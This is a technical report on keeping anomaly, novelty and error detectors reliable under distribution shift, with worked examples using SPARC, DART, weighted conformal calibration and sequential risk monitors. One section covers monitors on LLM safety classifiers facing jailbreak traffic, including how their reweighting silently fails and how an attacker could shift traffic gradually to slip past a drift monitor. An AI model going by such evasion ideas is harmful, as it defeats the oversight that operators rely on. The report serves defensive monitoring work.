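NFAD fixes its nuisance directions before deployment, so it is built to cancel only the changes someone anticipated. Once new conditions arrive, engineers can measure them. A factory inspector can pick out a few good parts from the new lot, and a road camera supplies thousands of unlabelled images. Labelled examples from before the change may still be useful if engineers give more weight to those that resemble the new inputs. All three approaches leave the neural network frozen and adjust the features, the reference averages or the threshold.

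### A few verified-normal images

*SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the features that a frozen network passes to an inspection detector. It needs two to eight images of verified good parts from the new lot. The network divides each image into a grid and computes a feature vector for each cell, and SPARC treats each cell separately.

1. Take the feature vectors for that cell from the k verified images and compute their mean, μ.
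2. Subtract μ from each vector and find the directions in which the remainders differ. There are at most k − 1 of these, because the remainders add up to zero. Store them as the columns of a matrix V, perpendicular and of length one.
3. For any feature vector f at that cell, remove the part of its deviation from μ that lies along those directions:

f′ = f − VVᵀ(f − μ).

4. If the detector compares new images with stored training features, as PatchCore does, correct the stored features in the same way. Then score new images as before.

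The correction requires no training and no examples of defects. Eight images give at most seven directions per cell, in a feature space that has 1,536 dimensions in one of the networks tested. NFAD removes the same 32 directions in every cell, but a new lamp may affect the edge of a part differently from its interior. In a comparison across four benchmarks, using a separate subspace for each cell raised average image AUROC by 4.6 points, compared with 0.8 points for a single subspace shared by all cells.

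Suppose a detector has stored a normal part at (0, 0) in a two-dimensional space and scores new parts by their distance from it. Two verified parts from the new lot lie at (2, 1) and (4, 1). Their mean is (3, 1) and they differ only in the first coordinate, so the correction sets every first coordinate to 3, including the stored part's. A good part at (6, 1) was 6.1 from the stored part and is now 1 away. A scratched part at (4, 3) was 5 away and is now 3 away. The scratched part now scores as more anomalous than the good part, which had the higher score before the correction.

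The good part's remaining distance of 1 is a constant offset. Both verified parts have the same second coordinate, so SPARC detects no difference between them there and leaves the offset in place. If a new lamp had moved every image by the same amount, SPARC would have changed nothing. Han and colleagues also tried subtracting the mean, which made little difference to PatchCore once SPARC had corrected its features but lowered the AUROC of another detector, AnomalyDINO, by 34.5 points.

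The offset can push every good part over a fixed threshold, so the operator may also have to reset the threshold. The eight verified images can't be used for this, because each one's deviation from the mean μ lies entirely within the subspace. The correction therefore moves all eight exactly onto μ and gives them identical scores, so the operator needs additional good parts to set the threshold.

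### Most of SPARC's gain came from familiar objects

Han and colleagues tested SPARC on two benchmarks with deliberate shifts, AeBAD-S (the set of engine blades) and MVTec AD 2. MVTec AD 2 is a harder successor to MVTec AD, with eight product categories and test images under lighting that is absent from the training set. For comparison, they also used VisA and RAD, two inspection benchmarks without a deliberate shift. The table gives the change in image AUROC, in points, with eight verified images.

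| Detector | MVTec AD 2 | MVTec AD 2, new objects only | AeBAD-S | VisA | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | +14.8 | +0.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 | +4.0 |
| PaDiM | +21.7 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| SPADE | +17.2 | +3.1 | +5.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 |
| AnomalyDINO | +10.3 | +0.7 | +1.8 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| SubspaceAD | +14.9 | +5.4 | +14.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| WinCLIP | +16.4 | −0.7 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +3.0 |
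| MuSc | +33.1 | +0.3 | +8.2 | −1.4 | −3.2 |

The seven detectors gained an average of 13.8 points across the two benchmarks with a shift. PatchCore rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2. On benchmarks without a built-in shift, the changes were mostly small, and some scores rose while others fell.

The third column greatly weakens this result. MVTec AD 2 can contain several photographs of the same scene under different lights, so in the main test the detector could be scored on one photograph of a scene when another was among the eight verified images. When Han and colleagues stopped scoring photographs of scenes that also appeared in the verified images, the average gain on MVTec AD 2 fell from 18.3 points to 1.6. This is probably because two photographs of one object deviate from the mean in similar ways, so a correction fitted to the first also removes most of what is unusual about the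 second.

Han and colleagues regard the main test as the intended use, because the verified images come from the lot that the detector then scores. But on a production line where each part passes the camera once, every part the detector scores is a new object. The smaller gains better predict the benefit on such a line, and only SubspaceAD's gain is large enough to matter much.

The verified images have to come from the new conditions. Han and colleagues found an average change over six detectors of +14.3 points with images from the new lot and −0.3 points with images from the training set. More images also help, at least in the main test. PatchCore gained 3.5 points on MVTec AD 2 with two images, 7.8 with four and 14.8 with eight.

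Mistakes in verification can reduce SPARC's benefit or make detection worse. PatchCore's gain from SPARC fell from 14.8 points to 8.0 when two of the eight verified images showed defective parts, and became a loss of 1.7 points when four did. With two defective images, PatchCore already located defects less accurately than it did without SPARC. SPARC removes the disagreements it finds in the verified images, including those caused by defects, which weakens the signal from similar defects in later parts.

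Even with eight good parts, the removed directions contain some evidence of defects. On MVTec AD 2, they held 12% of the squared length of defective patches' deviations from the mean, about 26 times what random directions would hold. NFAD's subspace had the same problem. SPARC also needs each part of the product to appear in the same cell every time, so it is poorly suited to products that reach the camera at arbitrary angles.

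### Following an unlabelled stream

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose DART, a novelty detector for classifiers that may encounter new classes. It adjusts itself using only the incoming data. They found that corruption such as noise or fog can ruin detectors that rely on training statistics. On corrupted photographs, the nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 37.8% and one version of the Mahalanobis score 26.3%, so both usually rated images of new classes as more familiar than images of known ones. Known and novel images still formed separate groups in feature space, but the corruption had moved those groups, so the old reference points were no longer useful for telling them apart.

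DART processes inputs in batches. At each of several network layers, it keeps two running averages of the features, p_K for known inputs and p_N for novel ones.

1. In the first batch, compute the MSP of every input and split the batch in two with Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. The average features of the confident group become p_K, and those of the other group become p_N.
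2. In each later batch, measure an input's distances d_K and d_N from the two averages and give it the score d_N / (d_K + d_N). An input 1 unit from p_K and 3 units from p_N scores 0.75. Higher scores mean more familiar inputs.
3. Apply Otsu's method to these scores and label each input known or novel. These are pseudo-labels, which nobody has checked.
4. Discard inputs that lie unusually far from the average of their own group, and compute the new group averages m_K and m_N from the rest.
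5. Update both running averages by exponential smoothing, p ← 0.8p + 0.2m.
6. Average each input's scores over the layers to get its final score.

The last step helps because different corruptions degrade the features in different layers. In one example, noise made known and novel inputs harder to tell apart in the late layers, while defocus did so in the early ones.

Errors in pseudo-labels can also perpetuate themselves. If p_K ends up among the novel inputs and p_N among the known ones, every later batch is mislabeled, which reinforces the error. DART therefore checks for this every tenth batch by computing a third average from the inputs with high maximum softmax probability (MSP). It swaps p_K and p_N if p_K is more than twice as far from this average as p_N is and also points in a less similar direction. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the check raised average AUROC from 74.3% to 77.7%.

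### What DART gains, and what it needs from each batch

Lee and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity to ImageNet photographs and to five sets of images from new classes. DART's average AUROC was 89.1%, compared with 80.0% for the next best detector and 72.8% for MSP. At a threshold that accepts 95% of images from known classes, DART accepted 19% of images from new classes, compared with 59% for the next best detector. On clean images, DART's AUROC was 96.1%.

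DART's improvement was uneven. With corrupted images, its AUROC on ImageNet-O, a difficult set of natural photographs from outside ImageNet's classes, was 66.6%, less than a point above the best competitor. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, DART scored 77.7%, well below the 83.6% of OODD, which collects unfamiliar-looking features during use. Unlike DART, however, OODD needs features from the training data.

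These tests used batches of 100 known and 100 novel inputs. Few deployed systems receive a mixture close to that, and Otsu's method always produces two groups, even if the batch contains no novel inputs. The least typical known inputs then get the label "novel" and shift p_N towards them. In a separate test on ImageNet, DART's AUROC was 96.5% when half the inputs were known and 93.9% when 80% were known, but only 70.3% when 90% were known.

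Lee and colleagues largely fixed this by starting with five balanced batches and then updating more slowly, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. AUROC was then 96.2% when 90% of inputs were known and 89.2% when 99% were. But someone has to assemble the balanced batches at the start of deployment, which requires a supply of novel inputs of roughly the right kind. An operator with such a supply could use it to build an ordinary detector.

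DART also relies on the known and novel inputs being corrupted to a similar degree. When Lee and colleagues corrupted the known images severely and the novel ones less so, AUROC fell below 0.4%, so DART ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. They suspect that the corrupted known images had lower MSP than the novel ones, which caused the MSP-based check for swapped averages to fail. They consider such a mixture unlikely because inputs from one place usually share the same conditions. That is reasonable for a single camera but less convincing for a fleet of cars that sends its images to one monitor, where a car with a dirty lens could send degraded images of familiar objects while a car with a clean lens sends a clear image of a new one.

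Even when DART works, it reports novelty, not whether the classifier can still read a corrupted image.

### Moving the threshold with weighted conformal calibration

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from labelled examples without changing the features. For a calibration example xᵢ with correct label yᵢ, let the score sᵢ be one minus the probability the model gives to yᵢ. The method picks a threshold q from these scores. For a new input, it forms a prediction set containing every class whose probability is at least 1 − q, and the system can abstain unless the set has exactly one member. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε, for an ε chosen in advance. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the correct label "coverage", but this report uses "set coverage" to distinguish it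 from coverage in selective classification.

After a covariate shift, some calibration examples represent the new inputs better than others. Weighted conformal calibration, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives example i the weight

wᵢ = p_new(xᵢ) / p_old(xᵢ),

the ratio of its probability density under the new conditions to that under the old ones. The threshold is the smallest q for which

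Σ_{i: sᵢ ≤ q} wᵢ ≥ (1 − ε)(Σⱼ wⱼ + w*),

where w* is the weight of the input the model is now judging. With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary method. The guarantee survives the shift if the weights are correct and labels still depend on inputs as before. Reweighting cannot repair a change in what the labels mean.

Suppose ε is 0.3 and the calibration set has nine images, seven from daytime with scores up to 0.25 and two from night with scores of 0.60 and 0.90. Without weights, the threshold is the seventh smallest score, 0.25. If night images now make up two thirds of the traffic instead of two ninths, each night image gets a weight of 3 and each day image a weight of 3/7. For a new night image, the right-hand side is 0.7 × (9 + 3) = 8.4. The seven day images contribute a total weight of 3, so both night images are needed to pass 8.4, and the threshold rises to 0.90. A two-class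 model that used to answer at 75% confidence would now answer only above 90%.

### A recalibration that failed without warning

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a version of this method on four classifiers that estimate the probability that a prompt sent to a language model is harmful. When a monitor detects a change in the scores, it triggers the reweighting. Leong tested the monitor and the reweighting separately.

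The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Leong ran it on 800 streams, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as paraphrased harmful requests. In 86.8% of the runs, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change triggered no alarm. The remaining runs all failed because of false alarms, never because the monitor missed the change altogether. With the window of 100, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the change.

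Leong warns that this measures detection of a change in the score distribution, not a loss of accuracy. Most of the changed prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a classifier that kept working perfectly would have scored the two sets very differently. An alarm could mean that the classifier was failing or that it was correctly reporting an increase in harmful requests.

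The reweighting needs density ratios, which nobody knows in practice. Leong estimated them by training a logistic regression to tell old inputs from new ones by their embeddings, the feature vectors inside the classifier, and used the regression's predicted odds that an input is new as the ratio. Leong limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10 to avoid extreme values.

For three of the four classifiers, almost every weight fell to the lower limit. The embeddings had 768 to 4,096 dimensions and the regression had only a few hundred examples, so it could separate old from new perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration example a near-zero probability under the new conditions. Equal weights cancel out of the formula, so the method again treated all 300 calibration examples alike. Only w*, which Leong fixed at 1, still had an effect, moving the threshold from about the 271st smallest calibration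 score to the 279th.

Nothing in the output revealed the failure. The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², is a common diagnostic, but it was close to its maximum of 300 because it measures only how even the weights are. An engineer should instead check how many weights are at a limit and whether the regression can still separate old data from new on held-out examples.

Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis restored useful weights for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the two large classifiers. Set coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, near the 90% target. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights collapsed with 128. Leong measured this improvement on only one kind of shift, the arrival of publicly collected jailbreak attempts.

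The classifiers may also have improved their set coverage by abstaining often. A classifier abstains by returning both "harmful" and "harmless", a set that always includes the correct label, so one that always abstained would have a set coverage of 100%. Leong did not measure how often the classifiers abstained. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones were all labelled harmful, so the test also went beyond the covariate shift that the method is meant to handle.

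A monitor's alarm threshold can also need recalibration. Leong set one using a uniform collection of harmless prompts, on which the false-alarm rate was 4.3%. The rate rose to 23.4% on a harmless mixture that also included code, creative writing and long conversations. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of that mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong did this for only one classifier, but recalibrating takes little effort and requires only traffic that somebody has good reason to believe is harmless.

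### When the detector learns the fault

Recalibration assumes that the new conditions are acceptable. If a harmful change is slow enough, each adjustment shifts the detector's baseline a little further toward it, and the detector may eventually classify the fault as normal.

Suppose a monitor listens to a pump and reduces each day's sound to one number, which rises by 0.1 a day as a bearing wears out. The monitor keeps a running average with DART's weights, 0.8 for the old average and 0.2 for the new value, and raises an alarm when a day's number exceeds the previous average by more than 1. If the number rises by v a day and the old average has weight r, the gap between them approaches

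v / (1 − r).

Here the gap approaches 0.5, so the alarm never sounds, however loud the pump becomes. A monitor that compared each day with the original average would sound an alarm on day 11. Slower updating also helps in this case: with r = 0.95, the gap would approach 2 and the alarm would sound on day 14. But even with this slower updating, the alarm would not sound for a bearing that wore at less than half the speed.

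DART carries its averages from batch to batch, and after ten updates only about 11% of the original average remains. Its check for swapped averages compares them with confident predictions in the current batch, so it would not detect that both had drifted far from where they began. Weighted conformal calibration instead keeps its old labelled examples, even when their labels no longer apply.

SPARC can restart from the same training features for each lot, so its errors need not accumulate. It also leaves the constant offset in place, so if a worn tool roughens all eight verified parts equally, the detector can still react to the roughness. If the tool roughens some of the eight more than others, the roughness becomes a disagreement between them and SPARC removes it. An inspector should therefore verify parts against the original specification, because comparing them with the previous lot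 would let the standard drop as the tool wears.

None of the three studies let a detector keep adapting during a slow harmful change, so they do not show how often this happens in practice. Leong's monitor, which had a frozen reference set, provides the closest evidence. When harmful prompts gradually replaced harmless ones over 50 steps, the monitor took 94 steps to react. When the replacement took 200 steps, the monitor took 210 and missed one stream in ten. Gradual change is harder to detect even without adaptation. An attacker could exploit this by altering traffic in small steps, waiting for the monitor to accept each change before making the next.

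With a frozen reference, a harmless but permanent change triggers alarms indefinitely, so Leong suggests a rolling reference for long deployments. Leong has not compared the two under gradual harmless drift. An operator can run both, using the rolling reference to detect sudden changes and the frozen one to measure how far conditions have moved since someone last confirmed they were acceptable. When the frozen reference raises an alarm, a person should investigate and replace the reference only if the change proves harmless. Each replacement then has a known date and a recorded reason, and an engineer can reverse it.

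The operator should keep a fixed set of known faults, such as scratched parts or recordings of worn bearings, and test the detector on them after every recalibration. If the detector no longer catches them, the operator should not put it into use. Old photographs and recordings may not resemble faults under the new conditions, so a factory should keep the scratched parts themselves and photograph them again under each new lamp.

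## Detecting falling accuracy when some labels arrive

A recalibrated detector can catch every known fault and still make more mistakes on new inputs. The most direct way to detect this is to compare its predictions with correct answers as they arrive, such as a radiologist's final diagnosis or an inspector's verdict on a sample of parts. A monitor that tracks only the error rate should not raise an alarm when a shift leaves that rate unchanged, but it can raise one when the meaning of the labels changes, even if the inputs look the same.

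Even with labels, a monitor can fail to separate harmful shift from harmless shift if it tests for any change in the data instead of a drop in accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two slow drifts in the share of one class. The classifier stayed accurate in one drift and got much worse in the other. They monitored both with a conformal test martingale, which accumulates evidence of any change in the data. It behaved similarly in the two cases, although they had built it from a score that reflects the classifier's mistakes. Its evidence can also shrink once the new conditions have lasted a while, even if accuracy is still low, because it only measures change.

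### Why daily tests raise false alarms

Suppose an engineer tests each day's labelled predictions separately for a rise in error, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90.

Pooling all the data since deployment makes successive tests more alike, which slows the growth in false alarms but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this growth by simulating coin tosses and computing an ordinary 90% lower bound on the probability of heads. When they checked the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance, it was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended. When they rechecked it as tosses arrived, it soon had been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the sequences. An engineer can compensate by giving each test a smaller share of the allowed error rate, but this wastes statistical power because it ignores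 how similar the tests are.

A confidence sequence solves the problem more efficiently. Let θₜ be the quantity of interest after t observations and Cₜ the interval computed from them. An ordinary confidence interval satisfies

for every t, P(θₜ is in Cₜ) ≥ 1 − α,

while a confidence sequence satisfies

P(θₜ is in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − α.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies the position of "for every t" as the key difference between the two guarantees. With the second, the engineer can look at the data as often as they like and stop at any moment, but the interval is wider. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) constructed an interval of this kind that stayed less than twice as wide as the ordinary one over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

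An engineer can build such a sequence by betting against claims about the error rate. Suppose the claim is that the error rate is at most 10%, and the engineer starts with one unit of money. Each wrong prediction multiplies the money by 2.8 and each right one by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair, and at lower error rates the engineer tends to lose money. If the claim is true, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20. If the error rate is instead 30%, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 20 predictions. The lower bound on the error rate is the smallest rate for which a bet of this kind has not yet reached 20 units.

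### An alarm with a known false-alarm rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this into a monitor for harmful shift.

1. Before deployment, measure the model's error on a labelled holdout sample from the training distribution. Compute an upper bound U on the true error there, with a chance of at most δ_S of being too low. An ordinary bound is enough, because this happens only once.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the rise in error that is acceptable.
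3. As labels arrive in deployment, compute a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk, the average error so far. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, with a chance of at most δ_T of ever being too high.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as Lₜ > U + ε.

If the running risk never exceeds the original error by more than ε, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This is because a false alarm requires either that U is below the true original error or that Lₜ is above the true running risk at some point, and the probabilities of these two events add up to at most δ_S + δ_T.

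The loss must be bounded, as it is when each prediction has a loss of 0 or 1, and the holdout sample must come from the original distribution. The deployment examples must be independent, but their distribution can keep changing in any way. The labelled examples must also be representative of the inputs on which the operator wants to measure error. The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how soon the monitor will detect harm. The open-source Python library MAPIE implements the test, with a worked example in *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*.

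Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the monitor on handwritten digits with a tolerance of ten points. It raised no alarm on clean digits. Of the corruptions they showed, only moving the digit within the image consistently triggered an alarm, though this looks like the mildest change to a person. Five retrained networks gave the same result. In a second experiment, a classifier for CIFAR-10 returned sets of labels, and the monitor tracked how often these sets lacked the correct label. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently triggered an alarm.

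### Eight months of invented errors

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier made 510 errors on 10,000 holdout images, an error rate of 5.1%. With δ_S = 2.5%, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 1.4 points, so U is 6.5%. With a tolerance of two points, the alarm threshold is 8.5%. Each month, the operator labels 2,000 randomly chosen images. For 0–1 errors, a closed-form bound by Howard and colleagues gives

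Lₜ = running error − 0.85 √[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ_T)) / t],

where t is the number of labels so far and δ_T is also 2.5%.

| Month | Conditions | Errors in 2,000 | Running error | Lower bound | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usual | 98 | 4.9% | 0.3% | No |
| 2 | Usual | 102 | 5.0% | 1.7% | No |
| 3 | Cloudy season | 107 | 5.1% | 2.4% | No |
| 4 | Cloudy season | 101 | 5.1% | 2.8% | No |
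| 5 | Loose camera | 318 | 7.3% | 5.2% | No |
| 6 | Loose camera | 325 | 8.8% | 6.8% | No |
| 7 | Loose camera | 311 | 9.7% | 7.9% | No |
| 8 | Loose camera | 322 | 10.5% | 8.9% | Yes |

The monitor raises no alarm for the cloudy season, however different the images look, and it detects the loose camera. But that alarm comes only at the end of month 8, although the error has tripled by month 5. The alarm is late because the four good months keep the running error low and the margins add further delay.

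Smaller rises take much longer to detect. If the error were 8.9% from the start, as it was when the nights lengthened in the earlier example, this monitor would need about 240,000 labels, or ten years. The closed-form bounds used here are loose when errors are rare, so Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the observed variance. By a rough calculation, the monitor would then need on the order of 10,000 labels, or five months.

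### Stretching a few labels with synthetic ones

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reduces the noise with inputs that nobody has labelled. A second model, or the deployed model itself, supplies synthetic labels for them, and a few true labels correct the resulting bias. Let u be the deployed model's loss according to the true label and ũ its loss according to the synthetic one. The error estimate at each time step is

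η × (average ũ on unlabelled inputs) + (average of u − ηũ on labelled inputs),

where η sets how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels. Suppose η is 1 and the synthetic labels imply an error of 9% on the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs, they imply 8% but the true error is 12%. The correction is four points, and the estimate is 13%.

The method, PPRM, averages these estimates over time and applies the same alarm rule. Its false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the synthetic labels. If the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, the two terms in ũ cancel on average, even if the second model guesses at random. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any η, as long as η is chosen using only earlier data.

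Poor synthetic labels reduce power because the terms in ũ cancel only on average, leaving their noise in the estimate. For example, a step might have one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs, with true and synthetic error rates both at 10% and η = 1. If the true and synthetic errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the estimate is 27% of what the true label alone would give. With no correlation, it is about twice what the true label alone would give, and the two variances are equal at a correlation of 0.53. PPRM therefore adjusts η using the last 60 steps, and η falls towards zero when the synthetic labels are uninformative. Synthetic labels also widen the range of values the estimate can take, which loosens the bound, so PPRM detects harm sooner only if the variance falls enough to compensate.

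The image experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise. Each step included one true label and 15 unlabelled images, and a much deeper network generated the synthetic labels. The true running risk crossed the tolerated level at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the monitor that used only true labels. A method with no true labels raised no alarm in the period tested. When the deployed model generated its own synthetic labels and the loss was the squared error of its probabilities, PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760 and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about 790.

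In another experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. The running risk crossed the tolerated level at step 280. PPRM detected this at about step 500, and the monitor with true labels alone at about step 530. Alarms came earlier with a better labelling model, on average at step 509 with the weakest of five and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. With η fixed at 1, the averages for these two models were 528 and 461. In image tests with an inaccurate labelling model, the adaptive version did about as well as true labels alone, while the fixed version could do worse.

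These gains are modest. In the image experiment, synthetic labels for more than 11,000 images saved 40 steps and 40 true labels. That is worthwhile if the second model takes little compute and a true label needs a specialist. The experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and a stricter limit would delay all the alarms. If true labels arrive only at some steps, the extended method uses a proxy for error at the others, so its guarantee depends on assumptions about that proxy.

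### Labels that arrive late

Labels often arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured this delay in a real fraud-detection system. The bank blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, and it took a week to ten days to block a large majority.

Label delay that doesn't depend on the outcome only postpones the alarm. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves this for a related betting monitor, which processes labels in the order they arrive and fixes each bet before seeing the next batch. In fraud detection, though, the delay probably depends on the outcome. Investigators quickly confirm the frauds that the model flagged, while the ones it missed may surface only when a customer complains. The earliest labels would then make the model look better than it is. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference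 for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a similar problem in trials, where a treatment can change which outcomes are known by a given date.

The simplest remedy is to wait the same time for every case. A bank could leave out all transactions less than two weeks old, including those with labels, and evaluate each day's transactions together. This delays every alarm by two weeks but removes most of the bias. Waiting can't reveal frauds that nobody reports. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their card statements.

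### Labels only for flagged cases

Investigators also have time to check only some alerts, so most labels that arrive quickly are for cases the system flagged. Researchers call these selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors learn the true diagnosis only for patients they chose to test, and cites evidence that evaluating a model on those patients alone can badly misstate its performance.

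Suppose a system flags 5% of inputs and only those are labeled. If the model errs on 40% of flagged inputs and 3% of the rest, its overall error is 4.85%, but the error among labeled inputs is 40%. If a shift then raises the error on unflagged inputs to 10%, the overall error more than doubles to 11.5%, while the error among labeled inputs stays at 40%. The monitor would never detect the change, however many labels it received. Synthetic labels don't help, because PPRM's correction would come from the flagged inputs alone.

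Statistical adjustment can sometimes correct the bias. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under two conditions. The choice of which cases to label must be unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded data, and every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled. A doctor who orders tests because a patient looks unwell may violate the first condition, and a bank that never investigates unflagged payments violates the second.

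Labelling some unflagged cases at random is safer. If the operator labels every flagged case and 2% of the others, and counts each label from the second group 50 times, the estimated error is correct on average. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, show how to choose the cases efficiently. They divide the inputs into groups, sample each group in proportion to its size, and within each group favour cases the model is likely to have got wrong. On handwritten digits, where the classifier's error was 1%, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 chosen at random. The gain was smaller on a breast-cancer dataset (1.65 times) and on credit defaults (1.42 times).

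Their method estimates the error from one batch at a time. In a monitor that runs continuously, a single error with a weight of 50 counts as 50 errors, and the confidence sequence has to allow for that. Very unequal sampling rates can therefore cancel much of the saving.

### Averages that hide recent or local failures

The running error in the traffic-sign example took months to reflect the loose camera. A test started in month 5 would have had an error of 15.9%, with a lower bound of 11.3%, and raised an alarm that month. Nobody knows in advance when to start, so Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and acting on the first to raise an alarm. This weakens the guarantee. If each test has a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm and a new one starts each month, a false alarm will eventually come, though the average time to one is at least 20 months.

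Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current error instead of the running average. They bet against the claim that the error has stayed within a limit at every step, and bet little or nothing while past errors average below the limit. In one experiment, an outlier detector flags an image when a classifier spreads its probability too evenly over the classes. The detector's error includes both missed outliers and flagged normal images. As the share of outliers grew in steps, comparing the average observed error with the limit gave too many false alarms. The betting test kept false alarms within the 10% allowed but reacted later. Late shifts still take longer to detect, because many earlier low errors hold the average down. Using only the latest observations speeds up detection but makes false alarms more likely.

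The choice depends on what the operator would do about a short drop in accuracy. A hospital might want to know about one bad week even if the yearly average is acceptable. A team that can only retrain its model might prefer the running average, which responds to lasting drops.

Failures confined to a subgroup need their own test. If one type of sign makes up 2% of images and its error rises from 5% to 100%, the overall error rises by 1.9 points. That is within the two-point tolerance, so the monitor should not raise an alarm. A separate test for that type would get only 40 labels a month, but it would detect the failure within the first month if the test and the failure started together. Running ten such tests, each with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. Detecting less drastic failures in small groups would need extra labels.

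### Setting the tolerance from costs

The experiments above use round tolerances such as five or ten points, which suit a demonstration. An operator should derive the tolerance from the cost of errors and the cost of responding. Timans and colleagues mention stopping a production line as one possible response to an alarm. If a repair costs C, its benefit lasts for N predictions and each error costs c, the repair pays for itself when the rise in error exceeds

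C / (Nc).

Suppose refitting the cameras costs 20,000, each error costs 1, and the cameras will process 1.2 million images before the next scheduled service. Refitting breaks even if the error rate rises by 1.7 percentage points, so a tolerance of two points is reasonable. If each error costs 10, the break-even rise is 0.17 points, and with a two-point tolerance, the operator could lose far more than the refit costs.

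A smaller tolerance is useful only if the margins shrink too. In the example, the holdout sample alone added 1.4 points to the threshold. Reducing that margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million labelled images with Hoeffding's inequality, and still several hundred thousand with a bound that adapts to the variance. If errors are that expensive, the operator may do better to service the cameras more often than to wait for an alarm.

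## Detecting falling accuracy without labels

The monitors in the previous section need at least a few labels from deployment, and sometimes none arrive in time. If a model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, the label can take up to two weeks to arrive, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound. Until then, the operator has only the model's inputs and outputs from which to infer whether the error rate has risen.

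### Two worlds with the same inputs

Without further assumptions, no amount of unlabelled data can show whether a classifier's accuracy has fallen. Take any stream of inputs and any classifier f. Suppose that f labels every input correctly in one world and incorrectly in another. The inputs, features and predictions are identical in both worlds, so a monitor that uses only these raises an alarm equally often in both. If it detects the failure in the second world 95% of the time, it also raises a false alarm in the first world 95% of the time.

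Methods for estimating accuracy without labels usually assume that labels depend on inputs as they did in training. This assumption is enough if the new inputs resemble ones that somebody has already labelled. For example, the operator of the traffic-sign classifier from the first section knows its error rate on night images and can count new night images without labelling their signs. When the nights lengthen, the operator can multiply each group's old error rate by its new share and add the results, which gives the correct overall error of 8.9%.

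The assumption is much less useful for unfamiliar inputs. Suppose 10% of the images now show signs half covered in snow, and the labelled data contain no such images. The error on the other 90% is still 5.1%, but the labelled data don't constrain the error rate on the snowy signs, so the overall error could be anywhere from 4.6% to 14.6%. A monitor that raises an alarm here relies on a further assumption about how models behave on unfamiliar inputs, and methods differ mainly in which assumption they make.

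### Predicting errors with a second model

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. This can be easier than predicting the label. If a road-sign classifier fails mainly on night images, the second model can predict those errors by recognising that an image was taken at night, without identifying the sign.

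The simplest approach is to use these predicted errors in place of the true ones in Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, which compares the running risk with the error before deployment. But the predictions are often poor, explaining only 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors in the main experiments. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use only the ranking of the predictions, reasoning that a model can be wrong about the size of errors and still separate large ones from small ones.

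1. Train the error estimator on labelled examples that the first model did not train on.
2. On further labelled examples, choose two cut-offs. An input counts as high-error if its true error is above the first, and the estimator flags it if its predicted error is above the second. Among pairs of cut-offs for which at most 20% of flagged inputs are not high-error, choose the pair that catches the most high-error inputs.
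3. Record two shares of these labelled examples: h, those flagged correctly, and b, those flagged wrongly.
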